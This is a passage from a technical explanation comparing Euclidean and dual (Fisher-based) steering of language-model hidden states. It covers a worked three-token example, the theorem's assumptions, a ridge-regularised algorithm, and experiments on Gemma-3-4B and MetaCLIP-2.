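For a large change in the score, the quadratic form is a poor guide, and the natural problem is to minimise the exact divergence KL(p_λ₀ ‖ p_λ) from the starting vector λ₀ over all λ with β·λ = c. At the minimum, the mean unembedding vector has moved parallel to β:

μ(λ) = μ(λ₀) + tβ for some number t.

Park and colleagues call this dual steering. Euclidean steering adds β to λ, whereas dual steering adds β to the mean μ and then solves for the context vector that has this mean. They argue that λ and β transform differently under a change of coordinates, so the prediction that λ + tβ describes depends on the coordinate system, while the one that μ + tβ describes doesn't.

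A model with three tokens shows the difference on their prompt "He is my". The unembedding vectors are (0, 0) for "father", (1, 0) for "mother" and (½, 1) for "friend", and the hidden state starts at λ = (−3, 0.7). The concept direction is β = (1, 0), and the aim is to make "father" and "mother" equally likely.

| | λ | father | mother | friend | KL from the start | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
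| Start | (−3, 0.7) | 0.667 | 0.033 | 0.300 | 0 | 0 |
| Euclidean steering | (0, 0.7) | 0.249 | 0.249 | 0.502 | 0.436 | 0.515 |
| Dual steering | (0, −0.16) | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.300 | 0.352 | 0.599 |

Only "friend" has a nonzero vertical coordinate, so the vertical coordinate of μ is the probability of "friend". Moving μ horizontally does not change that probability. Euclidean steering raises it from 30 to 50 per cent. The causal step does the same because C is diagonal for these three vectors.

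If the steering continues until "mother" is as far ahead as "father" was at the start, both methods arrive at (3, 0.7), where "friend" is back at 30 per cent. They differ only in the path they take. Along a straight line between two context vectors, each token's probability is proportional to a weighted geometric mean of its probabilities at the two ends, which favours tokens that are likely at both ends, such as "friend". Park and colleagues show the same effect in an image–text model with the captions "a black dog" and "a white dog". Halfway between the two context vectors, a picture of a black-and-white dog is more probable than at either end. Along a straight line between the two means, black dogs and white dogs both stay likely instead.

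Euclidean steering does better in the last column of the table. Of all the context vectors that make "father" and "mother" equally likely, the Euclidean one has the smallest reverse divergence and the dual one has the smallest forward divergence. The Euclidean result is expected, because adding a vector v to λ always reaches a given average of v·γ_y with the least reverse KL. For large steps, which method changes the prediction least therefore depends on the direction of the divergence. The better argument for dual steering is that it leaves the probability of "friend" alone.

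### The theorem and its assumptions

Park and colleagues prove a general version of the "friend" result. They sort the vocabulary into pairs that differ only in the target concept, such as "father" and "mother", and neutral tokens such as "friend". The off-target distribution records the total probability of each pair and the probability of each neutral token, and ignores how a pair divides its total. A prediction is concept-factorizable if every pair divides its total in the same proportion. For such predictions the divergence splits into two parts:

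KL(p_λ₀ ‖ p_λ) = m · KL(concept) + KL(off-target),

where m is the probability of all the pairs together at the start, and KL(concept) compares the proportions within the pairs. In the "friend" example the concept part is 0.352 nats for both methods, and Euclidean steering adds 0.084 nats of off-target change.

The theorem also assumes an ideal probe, for which the probability of the concept depends on λ only through β·λ. Fixing this score therefore fixes the concept part of the divergence. The probability of the pairs, m, is also fixed because it is measured at the starting point, so the λ that minimises the total divergence also minimises the off-target divergence. In the reverse divergence, m is instead the probability of the pairs after the step. A method that minimises the reverse divergence can therefore lower the total by moving probability out of the pairs, which is how Park and colleagues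 explain the leakage to neutral tokens under Euclidean steering.

Both assumptions hold exactly if all pairs have the same difference vector β and no bias terms interfere, because every pair then has log-odds β·λ. Real pairs have somewhat different difference vectors. Wang and colleagues show that a prediction is factorizable at λ exactly when all pairs have equal log-odds at λ, and that equal log-odds at one context vector don't guarantee equal log-odds at another. If "father" is 20 times as likely as "mother" but "uncle" is only twice as likely as "aunt", the concept part becomes a sum with a separate term for each pair. These terms can change while β·λ stays fixed, so the vector with the smallest total divergence need not have the smallest off-target part. Dual steering still gives the smallest total divergence for a given score, since that part of the theorem needs neither assumption.

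An imperfect probe causes a subtler problem. Suppose the true direction for capitalisation in the five-token example is (0, 1), but the fitted probe is β = (0.1, 1). At λ = (−6, −2), where "king" and "King" have 98 per cent of the probability, the step along F⁻¹β that raises the score by 1 is (1.13, 0.89). It raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" more than those of "King" against "king", because "queen" is so unlikely here that raising its logit barely changes the prediction. The Euclidean and causal steps are both (0.10, 0.99), close to what the user wanted, and the change in the prediction is only 7 per cent larger. Minimising that change thus exaggerates whatever part of the probe's error has little effect on the prediction in the current context, a weakness that a fixed matrix doesn't have.

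Park and colleagues found a sign of this in their own models. Points on the dual steering paths had a lower concept probability than ordinary test contexts with the same β·λ, so the probe was not ideal off the training data. They compared methods at equal concept probability instead of equal β·λ so that this shortfall would not make dual steering look better than it was.

### The algorithm

One can't simply compute μ(λ₀) + tβ and look up its context vector. The mean is a weighted average of unembedding vectors, so it can never leave their convex hull, and for large t the target lies outside. Park and colleagues therefore follow the path in small steps. A small step Δλ moves the mean by about F(λ)Δλ, so moving the mean along β requires solving F(λ)Δλ = εβ for a small ε. Their algorithm repeats four operations:

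1. Compute the prediction and the covariance F at the current λ.
2. Add a ridge term αI, a small multiple of the identity, to F.
3. Solve (F + αI)v = β for v.
4. Move λ by a fixed distance η along v.

It stops when the concept probability first reaches 0.9999, since beyond that point the prediction usually collapses onto a single token.

Recomputing F matters because the best direction changes as the hidden state moves. In the "friend" example, it is (1, −0.45) at the start and (1, 0) at the halfway point. A single step along the starting direction, long enough to equalise the probabilities of "father" and "mother", would overshoot and cut "friend" from 30 to 21 per cent.

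The algorithm solves the linear system with the conjugate-gradient method, which needs only products of F with a vector, so it never builds F. Each product takes one multiplication by the unembedding matrix and one by its transpose. Park and colleagues use 20 iterations and the 20,000 most likely tokens. Their language model has roughly 262,000 tokens and 2,000 dimensions, so building the full matrix would take about 10¹² multiplications per step, while the iterations take about 2 × 10⁹.

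The algorithm adds the ridge term αI because F is often nearly singular. For example, in a context that predicts only "father" and "uncle", Fv = β has no usable solution when β is a gender direction. Let ν_i be an eigenvalue of F and β_i the component of β along its eigenvector. The corresponding component of v is β_i/(ν_i + α). This is close to the component of F⁻¹β when ν_i is much larger than α, and close to the Euclidean step β_i/α when ν_i is much smaller. The algorithm therefore mixes the two methods, and α sets the eigenvalue scale around which it shifts from one to the other.

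Park and colleagues set α to 0.005 for both of their models. With that value in the five-token example at (−8, −8), where both eigenvalues of F are below 0.0006, the gender step is (1, −0.015) instead of (1, −0.200), so dual steering is almost Euclidean at first. As steering raises the probability of the target tokens, the variance along β grows and F outweighs α. In the experiments, the angle between β and the movement of the mean first shrank, as expected, then widened again when the mean approached another edge of the convex hull.

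The ridge term also makes the step depend on the coordinates again, because F transforms with the coordinates but an identity ridge does not. Picozzi tested this on the final hidden state of Pythia-410M with 12 prompts by changing the coordinates, solving for the step with a fresh identity ridge, and mapping the step back. The result differed from the original step by a median of 1.23 times the original's length, and always by at least 0.54 times. When Picozzi transformed the ridge matrix along with F, the two steps agreed to twelve decimal places.

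Any ridge matrix that transforms like F would solve this problem, and C is one. The step (F + αC)⁻¹β would be the same in all coordinates, and where F is nearly zero it would approach the causal step instead of the Euclidean one. Neither Park and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tries this. Wang and colleagues set α to the median positive eigenvalue of their matrix, which makes the solution independent of the overall scale of the hidden states but not of other coordinate changes. The fixed step length η is also measured in the Euclidean norm, but while the steps are small it only affects how fast λ moves along the path.

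### The experiments

Park and colleagues ran dual steering on Gemma-3-4B, an open-weight Google language model, and on MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions with images. In MetaCLIP-2, the context vector comes from the caption, and the image vectors take the place of the unembedding vectors.

For Gemma, the concepts were three changes of verb form (to the third person, the "-ing" form and the past tense) and the change from English to French. The experiments used over 300 token pairs, with the language model Claude identifying the base form of each verb. The contexts came from 10,000 web texts and were kept only if the concept's word pairs supplied the three most likely next tokens and most of the probability, a test that Wang and colleagues later adopted. For MetaCLIP-2, the concepts were changes of colour, shape or object, such as blue to red or dog to cat, in generated pictures and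 in photographs from the COCO dataset. A picture with both a dog and a cat counts as neutral, because swapping the animals gives the same kind of picture.

They built one direction for each concept from the difference between the target and base groups' average context vectors, and another from the difference between the groups' average mean unembedding vectors. Both directions separated the two groups well in held-out contexts. However, only the difference of unembedding means transforms like β under a change of coordinates. The difference of context vectors transforms like a step in λ, so adding it to λ is consistent, but using it as a probe in dual steering repeats the mixing of vector types that Park and colleagues criticise.

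Three measures, all plotted against the concept probability, recorded the off-target change:

- the total probability of all the pairs, which should stay constant;
- the KL divergence between the off-target distributions before and after steering;
- the change in the ranking of the off-target outcomes, computed from the inverse ranks and weighted by the original probabilities. An outcome with probability 0.5 that falls from first to second place adds 0.5 × (1 − ½) = 0.25.

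Dual steering did better than Euclidean steering on all three measures when steering from English to French, from yellow to green in the generated pictures, and from carrot to broccoli in the photographs. Gemma continues one of the contexts, "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and", with verbs such as "maintain" and "operate". Dual steering moved their probability directly to "maintains" and "operates", while Euclidean steering gave a large share of the probability to "to" along the way. On the caption "a photo of one cat", Euclidean steering towards "dog" temporarily made a picture of a cat and a dog the most likely.

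The authors report the results only as curves averaged over contexts and give no summary number for the size of the improvement. The choice of contexts favours the theory, because the pairs hold most of the probability from the start.

Euclidean steering sometimes did as well as dual steering. When Park and colleagues added the difference of average context vectors to λ, the total probability of the pairs stayed nearly constant for several concepts, and the off-target KL divergence was also low. They explain this with the reverse divergence, under which probability has no tendency to leak when the pairs' total is constant. The total tends to stay constant when almost all the probability starts on paired tokens and the direction raises their logits above those of neutral tokens. The ranking of the off-target outcomes could still shift a good deal, so they prefer dual steering even in these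 cases. This exception matters because adding a difference of average hidden states is one of the most common ways to steer a model.

### The comparison nobody has run

Park and colleagues use Euclidean steering, with either of the two directions, as the only baseline in their experiments, including those in the appendices. They discuss the causal inner product as related work but don't steer with C⁻¹β. Wang and colleagues compare their method with five published steering methods and with Euclidean steps. Picozzi's baselines are Euclidean steps and a standard method that adds an average difference of hidden states. None of these comparisons uses C. There appears to be no published test of F⁻¹β against C⁻¹β in a trained model.

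The results for Euclidean steering apply to the causal step only in models where C is close to a multiple of the identity, as it seems to be in LLaMA-2. In Gemma-2B, the Euclidean and causal heatmaps looked very different. If the same holds for Gemma-3-4B, beating the Euclidean step there is little evidence of beating the causal one.

Part of the answer needs no steering, because the cost ratio of Wang and colleagues, with M = C, can be computed for the causal step in any context and with any probe. Picozzi tested a closely related formula, for Euclidean steps and with the ridge included, in 11 models at a quarter, half and three-quarters of their depth. Across 3,515 measurements, the median ratio of the Fisher step's measured advantage to its predicted advantage was 0.967. The ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.76 as the requested change grew tenfold, so the formula overstates the advantage for larger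 steps.

The advantage also shrank towards the output. Euclidean steps caused on average 11.8 times as much off-target divergence as Fisher steps at a quarter of the depth, and 6.6 times at three-quarters. These measurements don't cover the final layer, but they suggest that the gain there is smaller than at the layers where people usually steer. For those earlier layers, *FishBack* by Wang and colleagues replaces F with the pulled-back matrix JᵀFJ. At the final layer, its solution becomes the step along F⁻¹β.

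### One matrix for a whole text

The context changes with every token a model writes, so a steering vector chosen for one token may not suit the next. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, add a separate vector to the final hidden state at each position of the answer. They adjust these vectors to raise a reward, such as a score for how well the answer matches people's preferences, minus a penalty for changing the predictions. The penalty is half the quadratic form in the average of F over texts that the unsteered model writes. This average gives one fixed matrix per position. Like C, the matrix does not depend on the current context, but its weights come from the model's own predictions.

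Steering an early token also changes the text that follows, and therefore the divergence at every later position. Entesari and colleagues prove that ignoring this effect, and keeping the matrix fixed while the vectors change, introduces errors in the penalty's gradient of second order in the size of the vectors. The gradient itself is of first order, so the approximation is good for small vectors, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for large ones.

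They tested the method on preference and coding tasks with four models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters. It reached the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task, with diversity and coherence comparable to those of Best-of-N, which generates several answers and keeps the best one. These rewards depend on the whole method, including the search for high-reward answers, so they are only indirect evidence for the choice of matrix.
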